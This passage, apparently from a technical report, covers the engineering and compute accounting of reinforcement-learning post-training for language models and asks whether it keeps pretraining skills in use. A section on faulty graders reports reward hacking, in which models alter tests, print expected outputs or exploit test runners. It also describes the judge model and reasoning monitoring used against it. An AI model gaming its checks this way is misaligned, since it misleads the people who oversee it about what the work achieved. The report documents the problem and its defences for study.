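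The usual correction is the importance ratio, the probability of an answer y according to the trainer divided by its probability according to the generator:

ρ = π_train(y) / π_gen(y)

For example, the generator might give the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so it produces the answer 20% of the time. If the trainer computes 0.5 and 0.2 for the same tokens, the answer should appear only 10% of the time under the trainer's probabilities. The answer then appears twice as often as it should, and multiplying its update by ρ = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 corrects for that. The same ratio can correct for staleness, when the generator actually has older weights than the trainer.

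Small differences add up over a long answer. In Beam's run, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.0085 per token, or less than 1%. If such differences were independent and equally likely in either direction, they would typically add up to about 0.85 over 10,000 tokens, making the ratio for the whole answer about 2.3 or 0.43. A few answers with extreme ratios can then dominate an update. Some teams cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio exceeds a limit, which makes training steadier but reintroduces some bias. Others correct each token separately, which also reintroduces some bias.

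*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traces much of the problem to bfloat16, the 16-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 256. FP16, another 16-bit format, has finer steps, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001, compared with 1.008 in bfloat16. But FP16 can't represent numbers above about 66,000, while bfloat16 goes up to about 3 × 10^38, which makes bfloat16 safer for pretraining. Qi and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's values have already settled into a range that FP16 can handle.

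To test this, the researchers needed problems that a sound method should be able to master. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model try each problem in a standard mathematics set 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained the model on these problems with several methods, repeating the main comparisons in two software frameworks.

| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Result |
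|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% in the two frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, discarding answers with high ratios | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic method with the plain importance ratio | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Generating in 32 bits while training in bfloat16 also prevented collapse, but it made generation nearly three times slower. FP16 also helped in runs with a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both are small by frontier standards, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's narrow range could cause trouble in extremely large models.

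Other teams have kept bfloat16 and used 32 bits only where errors do the most damage. While training its M1 reasoning model, the Chinese company MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the last layer, which turns the model's results into token probabilities, so it computed that layer in 32 bits in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to a simple training method, the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from their finished method barely affected the same 8-billion-parameter model but hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fix failed to prevent collapse. The fix seems to help most when a method has no other protection against mismatch.

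Sampling rules can also create a mismatch. To keep one odd token from ruining a long rollout, Beam's generators chose only among the most likely tokens, which together held 99% of the probability, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. A probability of 0.495, for example, became 0.50. Without the same rescaling, the trainer would have introduced an error of about 1% on every token. To prevent this, Reflection AI recorded the set of allowed tokens at each position and had the trainer use it.

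Engineers diagnose the mismatch by comparing the two sets of probabilities throughout the run. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, every method that collapsed showed a growing mismatch first. Just after a restart, the generators have exactly the trainer's weights, so none of the mismatch comes from staleness. At that point, the gap between Beam's two sets of probabilities, by a standard measure, was about 40% of its usual size. The software therefore caused roughly 40% of the usual gap, and stale weights presumably caused most of the rest.

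### Experts that change between generation and training

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to these small differences. A router in the model scores the experts for each token, and the software uses the ones with the highest scores. Suppose a model uses one expert per token, and the generator scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.499, but rounding in the trainer reverses the two scores. The trainer then sends the token through a different set of parameters, so a tiny rounding error causes a large difference in the result.

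The common remedy is router replay. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. The trainer still decides how much each expert contributes. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

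share of expert e = exp(z_e) / sum of exp(z_k) over the experts k that the generator used

Here z is the trainer's own router score. If the generator used experts 3 and 7 and the trainer scores them at 2 and 1, they contribute 73% and 27%, even if the trainer's router scores another expert higher than expert 7. In one of the paper's experiments, a method with replay scored 34.00 when the weights were one version old and 33.13 when they were eight versions old, so staleness did little harm, but the comparison does not show that replay alone was responsible.

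A drawback of replay is that the recorded choices come from an older router. *Router Drift Control* (2026) objects that this changes the gradient, since the trainer adjusts experts that the current model might no longer use. It instead lets the trainer choose its own experts and discards the rollouts in which the choices have changed most. *PR2* (2026) keeps replay but predicts how the router is about to change and has the generators use the predicted choices.

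Another option is to freeze the router during training. Reflection AI did this with Beam but still needed replay, because the values entering the router changed as the rest of the model learned. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also tried freezing and two kinds of replay, alongside its own method. It measured stability by tracking how much of the routing stayed the same during training. With so many competing remedies, a team with a new model would probably have to test several.

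Routing can also crash a run. Some of Beam's rollouts sent so many tokens to a few experts that chips ran out of memory, even though the texts were within the length limit. Several of these rollouts were repetitive, but one incident occurred without repetition, after a change in the mix of tasks. Monitoring text length and total memory did not catch the problem, so Reflection AI concluded that engineers also need to monitor how tokens are spread over the experts.

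### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more probable, so over time the model may produce less variety. Engineers measure this variety with entropy, the sum of −p × log p over the possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. In an entropy collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer to a problem every time. All the rollouts then get the same score, so learning stops, even if a better answer exists.

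One cause is a limit that many methods place on each update. They stop reinforcing a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a threshold. This holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. With a threshold of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 1% only to 1.2%, but from 90% it can rise to 100%. A widely used fix, from a method called DAPO, raises the upper threshold without changing the lower one. Qi and colleagues used an upper threshold of 1.28.

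For M1, MiniMax changed the limit with a different method, CISPO, which caps the weight of a token that passes the threshold but keeps it in the update, whereas DAPO drops it. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached a higher ceiling than DAPO when they added it to a simple baseline. Within their finished method, the two reached similar ceilings, but CISPO got there faster and depended less on the exact threshold.

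An average can hide a loss of variety in one part of the output. Reflection AI tracked how improbable Beam's chosen tokens were, measured by −log p. The average rose from 0.37 to 0.50 over the run, which suggests more variety overall, but for tokens in the final answers it fell from 0.25 to 0.06. The answers had become very predictable, although the reasoning before them had not.

### Faulty graders and reward hacking

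A grader can give the wrong score. Training discourages good work if the grader rejects correct answers, and the model may learn to exploit a grader that accepts bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In programming tasks, the model can change the tests, write code that just prints the expected output, or exploit weaknesses in the program that runs the tests. The success rate that engineers watch then goes up even though the model gets no better at programming.

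Reflection AI added a second model as a judge. When a rollout in software engineering or terminal work passed its tests, the judge checked the final code changes against a list of known hacks. If it found one, the rollout got the same score as a failed attempt of equal length. If the judge failed to respond after several tries, the system could treat the rollout as a failure, so that an unchecked pass would not earn a reward. Engineers updated the list when the model found new hacks, and removed some of the tasks where hacks had appeared.

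They also monitored the model's reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not penalise it for them. A penalty might have taught the model to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. The judge is also a model and can make mistakes, and the report does not give the number of hacks the judge missed.

Many faults are in the task itself. A problem may omit information the model needs, contain its own answer, or be impossible to solve, which can encourage hacking. Others look harder than they are because the environment allows too little memory or time, or blocks a website the task requires. Engineers have to read the rollouts to tell these cases from hard problems, since either can produce a success rate of zero. Reflection AI did this after every round of experiments and kept removing tasks, preferring a smaller pool to unreliable scores.

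### Crashes in the environments

The containers the model works in can also fail. If the system counted such a failure as a wrong answer, it would discourage whatever the model had been doing at the time. RadixArk's system drops a group if one of its rollouts runs out of time, and can try the problem again later. Reflection AI discards rollouts that miss their deadline and uses a group only if enough of its rollouts finish.

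Some failures caused by the software that runs the tasks can look like the model's inability to solve them. Reflection AI, for example, first ran all its containers on gVisor, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine but didn't reproduce every detail of Linux. As the tasks became more complicated, a growing number ran into subtle bugs. The engineers moved the affected tasks to small virtual machines that behave more like ordinary Linux.

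The containers also need some network access, for instance to install software. Unrestricted access could let the model find answers online or disrupt outside services. Reflection AI therefore sent requests for software packages to its own copies of those packages and passed other traffic through a filter that recorded which container it came from.

Separating the parts of the system limits the damage from a crash. If a generator fails, the system can replace it while the trainer continues. A failure in the trainer or the coordinating program still stops the whole job, which then restarts from a checkpoint of the weights and the position in the task data. Reflection AI recorded 99 failures during Beam's main reinforcement-learning run, and 89 of them needed no human help. In one case, several racks of chips failed together and the batch lost about 7% of its groups, which the team considered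 acceptable.

### Predicting the result of a run

Pretraining teams use scaling laws to predict a large run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues set out to do the same for reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Instead of loss, they predicted the success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. A success rate can't go above 1, so they used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

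R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after using compute C, R_0 is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 0.2, its ceiling is 0.6 and B is 2, its success rate will be 0.4 at C_mid, 0.56 at three times C_mid and about 0.596 at ten times C_mid. More than tripling the compute in that last step raises the success rate by only about 0.036.

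Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. Their training method, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques, including continuous generation, CISPO and 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer. On their model and problems, it had a higher ceiling (0.61) than the methods they reproduced from DeepSeek, MiniMax and two other developers.

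They also found that small tests can mislead. Some methods did well at first but levelled off early, and some design choices became unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours. Runs with larger batches improved more slowly but ended with better performance. To check the finished method, the team removed one technique at a time and trained each version for 16,000 chip-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences mean little.

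The predictions held from the first part of a run to the rest of the same run, which is easier than predicting a large pretraining run from much smaller models. Nearly all the experiments used mathematics, with a little programming, and none involved long tasks with tools. The curve also assumes that the training problems stay the same. Reflection AI changed Beam's mix of tasks five times and reports no sign of a plateau. Between the 79% mark and the end of the run, the team added a harder set of software-engineering tasks, and Beam's score on DeepSWE rose from 35% to 41%. The run did not test whether the score would have risen as far without those tasks, but a team that keeps finding suitable new tasks may be able to raise the ceiling on performance.

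## How much computing post-training uses and how it is measured

At its largest, Beam's reinforcement learning used about 70% more chips than its pretraining. It did not necessarily do 70% more arithmetic, because most of those chips were generating text, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The same run can look small in FLOP and large in chip-hours (one chip occupied for one hour), so a figure for post-training compute is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

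### FLOP, chip-hours and money

FLOP count the arithmetic. Chip-hours count how long the hardware was in use, however busy it was, and multiplying them by a price gives the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert one into another like this:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

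cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's 989 trillion FLOP per second but has slower links between chips. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. The table shows what those utilisation ranges mean for a job of 10^23 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour.

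| Kind of training | Utilisation | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or fine-tuning | 35% | 80,000 | $160,000 |
| Pretraining or fine-tuning | 15% | 187,000 | $374,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20% | 140,000 | $281,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 562,000 | $1,120,000 |

The ranges overlap, so an efficient reinforcement-learning run can need fewer chip-hours than an inefficient pretraining run of the same size. The ranges are also uncertain assumptions. The appendix to the same article gives a range of 1–10% for reinforcement learning.

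Utilisation is low mainly because the model generates one token at a time. For every new token, the chip fetches the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the multiplications. In pretraining, the whole text is already available, so the chip can use each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens. Generating many answers at once helps because they share each fetch, but each answer in progress takes up more memory. Waiting for long rollouts and test suites lowers utilisation further.

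### Counting a reinforcement-learning run

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, the ones that the model uses for each token. Training on that token afterwards takes about 6N, as in pretraining. A whole run therefore takes:

FLOP = 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

Suppose a model has 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3. A laboratory trains it for 4,500 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, and the average answer is 10,000 tokens long.

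- **Answers:** 4,500 × 512 × 16 = 36.9 million
- **Tokens:** 36.9 million × 10,000 = 3.69 × 10^11
- **Updates:** 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (3.69 × 10^11) = 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP
- **Generation:** 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (3.69 × 10^11) = 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP
- **Total:** 1.09 × 10^23 FLOP

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. This run's updates alone use less than that, but its total, including generation, is over the limit, so the run would be legal only if the rule doesn't count generation.

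The total is under 4% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into pretraining DeepSeek-V3. The share is larger in chip-hours. At 5–20% utilisation, the run would take 153,000 to 613,000 H800-hours, or 6% to 23% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives for V3's pretraining.

Calendar time is separate from the amount of computing used. According to Epoch AI's article, DeepSeek served R1 to each user at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer takes 200 seconds. If every update waited for a fresh batch of answers, 4,500 updates would take more than ten days, however many chips the laboratory had.

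The formula leaves out several things that can add up to more compute than the generation itself. One is attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. The compute it uses per token grows with the length of the text and is unusually high in DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that attention in that model uses as much compute as the parameters at about 5,000 tokens. An answer that grows to 10,000 tokens is 5,000 tokens long on average while the model generates it, so attention would roughly double the compute used for generation. That alone would raise the total to about 1.36 × 10^23.

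Some methods also run every answer through a second copy of the model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a reference model, an earlier copy that the training software uses to penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. A copy of the same size adds 2N operations per token, which brings the example's total to about 1.64 × 10^23 operations.

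The count also leaves out other computing that depends on the tasks. A system that discards half its rollouts generates twice as many tokens as it trains on. A model that uses tools must process files and error messages as well as generate text, and a second model acting as judge needs its own chips. Each additional update on the same batch adds 6N per token. As with pretraining, the count also omits experiments and failed attempts.

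### Published shares, from DeepSeek-R1 to Composer 2.5

Outside estimates of post-training compute can be far off, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Soon after the model's release in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its main reinforcement-learning phase took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The estimate assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI took the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work and called it the biggest source of uncertainty.

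DeepSeek later published its own figures in the supplement. It used 101,000 H800-hours to train R1-Zero, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total of 147,000 would cost $294,000 at $2 per hour and equals 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3.

These hours rule out the earlier estimate. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours. At full 16-bit speed throughout, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At the faster 8-bit speed that Epoch AI used for V3, the maximum would have been 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

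The batch size is the likely cause. DeepSeek trained a smaller model in a similar way using 512 answers per step (16 for each of 32 questions), whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero used the smaller batch and Epoch AI's other assumptions held, the run took only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That would be 0.16% of V3's pretraining in FLOP but 3.8% in chip-hours, with utilisation of just over 1%. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI had dismissed utilisation of around 5% as unrealistically low.

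Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute also depends on the base model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost the same number as DeepSeek used for R1. Yet Epoch AI estimates that this was under 1% of pretraining FLOP, because Nvidia started from a Llama model that had taken more than ten times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1.

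For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the estimate is under 0.01%. That run had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem. But Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The shares leave out the compute that went into those models, so they understate the total compute needed to reach the final result.

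Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that all companies were spending little on reinforcement learning but were working to raise that to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI interprets as a figure for reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI calculated that, at that pace, reinforcement learning could catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

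Some companies now claim to have used at least about as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had extended reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model".

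The next figure disclosed was even larger, but it is harder to interpret. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. If the other 15% went into pretraining Kimi K2.5, the later training used 5.7 times as much compute as the pretraining. It isn't clear how much of the later training was reinforcement learning, since Cursor had also done continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5 for the previous version, Composer 2.

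Cursor gives no totals and does not define compute in either statement. The definition matters because two stages with equal chip-hours can differ greatly in FLOP. If pretraining ran at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would perform only a third as many FLOP in the same number of chip-hours. The statements are good evidence that post-training can now rival pretraining in size, at least for a company that starts from someone else's model. They can't show whether a particular run would exceed a FLOP limit.

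### GPT-5 and the cost of experiments

Post-training can also let developers train a better model with less compute than an older one needed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI did this with GPT-5. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

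Its example starts with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, roughly its guess for GPT-4.5. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give similar results, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is based on limited data and varies between tests, so these figures only indicate the scale of the saving.

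OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that it didn't because a larger model takes longer to run through its training tasks, and because OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments while competitors were gaining on it. Epoch AI expected these limits to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

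If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, a cap on cumulative compute set between the two models' totals would have allowed GPT-5 and prohibited GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI also says that when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger.

These comparisons cover only final training runs, and developers spend far more on the research that determines what to run. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, including post-training, with total spending on research and development compute. For OpenAI in 2024, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents the companies published when listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

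| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Estimated share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs, and its cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share would be about 12%.

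The shares also measure money, and final runs probably account for more of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Money is still a better guide than FLOP to how a research team spends its time, and by that measure most of the work comes before the run that a cap would be most likely to count. Denain and Wu add that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

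### What reinforcement learning buys

A laboratory that can no longer pretrain could put all its training compute into reinforcement learning. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks the returns would soon become very poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, the score rises from about 33% to 66% as compute for reinforcement learning increases by a factor of 100. In the other, it rises from about 20% to 80% as the trained model uses up to 100 times as much compute to answer each question.

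Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore adds about 16 points, while a tenfold increase in compute per answer adds about 30. Going from 20% to 80% takes a hundredfold increase in compute per answer. The same improvement takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, because each tenfold increase adds about half as many points.

Ord checks this against later models. Across o1 and o3, scores rise from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 10,000-fold. o3, which used ten times as much of this compute as o1, can reach the same score with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, which would be consistent with another tenfold increase, though OpenAI has not confirmed one.

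He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute was worth about a 1,000-fold increase in compute per answer. Doubling the number of tenfold steps again, from three to six, implies that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is about the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next up to GPT-4. That figure combines two rough estimates, so it is much weaker than the comparison within OpenAI's charts.

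At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total compute because they had done so little of it. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining, or by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that reinforcement learning could grow by another factor of 10 or 100 before further growth would add substantially to total compute.

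His explanation for the poor returns is in an essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token, which Ord puts at about 3 bits of information for most of the run. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for a whole rollout:

information = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

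Here p is the model's success rate on the problem. At 50%, a grade provides one bit of information, but at 90% it provides only 0.47 bits, because a pass was already likely. One bit spread over a 10,000-token rollout is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. Scores for partial success can carry more information, and a single bit about whether a program works may be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that the main drawback will be a loss of breadth, with models improving at the tasks developers train them on and much less at everything else.

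Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve by reasoning for longer, using more compute per answer is often more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. But it objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Ord's November 2025 paper had already included a version with numbers, which confirms the 100-fold range and settles the complaint about the axes. The evidence still comes mostly from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

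Epoch AI's other, stronger objection is that a better method can change the slope, and that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. It cites the ScaleRL experiments, in which the new method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests. Those experiments used far less compute than o1, so they show that the slope can change but not what it is at the frontier. Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore best read as an estimate for OpenAI's early methods.

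In its own analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI held that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's comparison with pretraining. They probably disagree partly because they attribute the same gain to different stages. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Epoch AI seems to attribute the resulting gain to post-training, while Ord attributes most of it to the extra compute used for each answer.

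A cap on training does not cover the compute used to answer questions, so a laboratory could let a retained model reason for longer without using its training allowance. It would pay for the extra reasoning every time someone used the model, though Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If Ord's slopes still held, tripling the length of the model's reasoning would produce the same gain as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

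## Does post-training keep pretraining skills in use?

The case that a team can stay ready for pretraining by doing only post-training has five premises:

1. Post-training occupies clusters about as large as pretraining does, for about as long.
2. It uses the same chips, networks and layers of software.
3. When it goes wrong, engineers need the same judgement to find the cause.
4. Whatever it leaves unpractised is minor, written down or quick to relearn.
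5. The same people do both kinds of work.

If one premise fails, the argument may still support a weaker conclusion, that post-training preserves some of the skills, or the skills of some of the staff. The technical reports and analyses described so far record chips, losses and test scores, but none directly measures how well engineers' skills transfer between pretraining and post-training. The argument therefore depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

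### Size and duration

Reflection AI's Beam is the best example of post-training on the scale of pretraining, since its reinforcement learning used more chips at its peak than its pretraining did. A developer can also continue post-training for a long time. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. The claim does not come from OpenAI.

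Other companies did much less post-training. The same article puts it at around 5% of pretraining compute for Qwen, the model family from China's Alibaba, and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Using 5% of the compute of a 90-day pretraining run would take four and a half days on the same chips at the same utilisation, or just under two weeks at a third of the utilisation, so staff would get little practice over a year.

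But those companies were free to pretrain. Under a pretraining-only cap, a laboratory would need another use for the chips meant for its next pretraining run, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. xAI's and Cursor's claims suggest that post-training can use that much compute. So the premise about size is plausible for a large laboratory under a permissive cap. It fails if the rules keep post-training runs small, and it may fail anyway if the laboratory would earn more by using the chips to serve customers.

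### One synchronised job or many loose ones

Pretraining and reinforcement learning coordinate chips differently, even on clusters of the same size. In pretraining, every chip contributes to every update, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips run generators that work almost independently, while a smaller group runs the training job.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers, and in each step every server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of running at half speed. If all of them belong to one synchronised job, at least one will be slow in 63% of steps, and each of those steps will take twice as long. The job loses about 39% of its speed. If the same servers generate rollouts independently, the cluster loses 0.05% of its output. Engineers therefore have to find a slow server quickly in the synchronised job, but can often leave one that is generating rollouts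 until someone has time.

The trainer in reinforcement learning is also a synchronised job, so the team gets some of this practice. The amount depends on the trainer's size. The table applies Llama 3's rate of interruptions per chip to three jobs. Only the last row shows a measured rate, and the Beam rows are projections.

| Synchronised job | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions in 90 days |
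|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer in Beam's reinforcement learning | 1,920 | 26 hours | 82 |
| Beam's pretraining | 6,144 | 8.3 hours | 262 |
| Llama 3's pretraining | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 698 |

A failure nearly every day is enough to keep a team competent at routine recovery. Failures every three hours are more demanding, because a slow restart then begins to take up a noticeable share of the run.

A laboratory could enlarge the trainer, but it would then need more generators to supply it. At Reflection AI's ratios of generating to training chips, a trainer as large as Beam's pretraining job would need another 24,000 to 33,000 chips for generation. Only a few companies could afford that, and they would have little reason to do it just to keep their pretraining skills in use.

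Below this level, the two kinds of work use the same chips, the same network, the same libraries for adding up gradients and much the same code for saving checkpoints. Reflection AI used a single program to update Beam's weights in both. The rest of a reinforcement-learning system has no counterpart in pretraining. For example, Kourabi and Patel mention that the developers of Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once, which is hard engineering that pretraining doesn't involve. The premise about shared hardware and software is therefore mostly true of the parts but much less true of the system as a whole.

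### The same judgement?

A NaN in pretraining and a collapsing success rate in reinforcement learning each have many possible causes. Engineers narrow them down in similar ways, by undoing recent changes one at a time or by comparing two computations that ought to agree. Reinforcement learning may even give better practice with numerical errors, because its engineers have to compare the trainer's probabilities with the generators' throughout the run, while a pretraining team may go a long time without checking its arithmetic so closely.

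Diagnosis also requires a sense of what is normal. A pretraining team can compare the loss with the curve it predicted. A reinforcement-learning team can't rely on the success rate in the same way, since cheating or a change of tasks can also move it. After three years of reinforcement learning, an engineer would know to distrust the score and read the rollouts, but would still have no feel for whether a small bump in a pretraining loss on day 20 matters. The GPT-4.5 team found that alarming curves turned out to be fine about half the time, and it's hard to see how anyone could learn to recognize the harmless ones by watching reinforcement-learning curves.

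Rare hardware faults also occur less often in a smaller job. ByteDance needed its elaborate replay test for 1.23% of failures. If the same share applied to the jobs in the table above, a trainer of Beam's size would need the test about once in 90 days, and a job of Llama 3's size would need it about nine times in the same period.

A laboratory could make up for some of this by having staff work through the logs of old pretraining runs, deciding at each alarm what they would have done and then checking what happened. This would cost almost nothing, and it might preserve more of the judgement than reinforcement learning does. But the logs would only cover faults in old chips and old code.

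### The twelve skills compared

The table below shows how much each kind of post-training exercises the twelve pretraining skills. "Fully" means the work comes up regularly and in much the same form. "Partly" means it comes up less often, on a smaller scale or in a different form, and "not" means it hardly comes up. The ratings are judgements and assume reinforcement learning on about Beam's scale. A team that used a few dozen chips would score lower on almost every skill.

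| Pretraining skill | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dividing a model among thousands of chips | Partly | Partly | Both use the same methods, but with fewer chips in any one training job. |
| 2. Tuning collective communication and finding slow chips | Partly | Partly | The trainer combines gradients at every step, but a slow generator delays few others. |
| 3. Saving checkpoints and recovering from failures | Partly | Fully | Fine-tuning often ends before much goes wrong. Reinforcement learning lasts long enough for regular failures. |
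| 4. Speeding up the training code during a run | Not | Partly | Fine-tuning ends too soon to repay the effort. In reinforcement learning, generation is often the bottleneck, so much of the effort goes there. |
| 5. Telling hardware faults from bugs | Partly | Fully | The same chips fail in the same ways, and reinforcement learning adds more possible causes. |
| 6. Judging loss spikes and odd trends | Partly | Partly | Fine-tuning has a loss curve, but a short one. Reinforcement-learning teams mainly watch scores, entropy and mismatch. |
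| 7. Finding low-precision errors | Partly | Fully | Training-inference mismatch makes these errors a constant concern in reinforcement learning. |
| 8. Tracking down rare bugs | Not | Fully | Rare bugs seldom appear in short runs. Long runs with many moving parts have plenty of them. |
| 9. Choosing the data mixture | Partly | Not | Fine-tuning data needs balancing, but there is very little of it. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders in place of text. |
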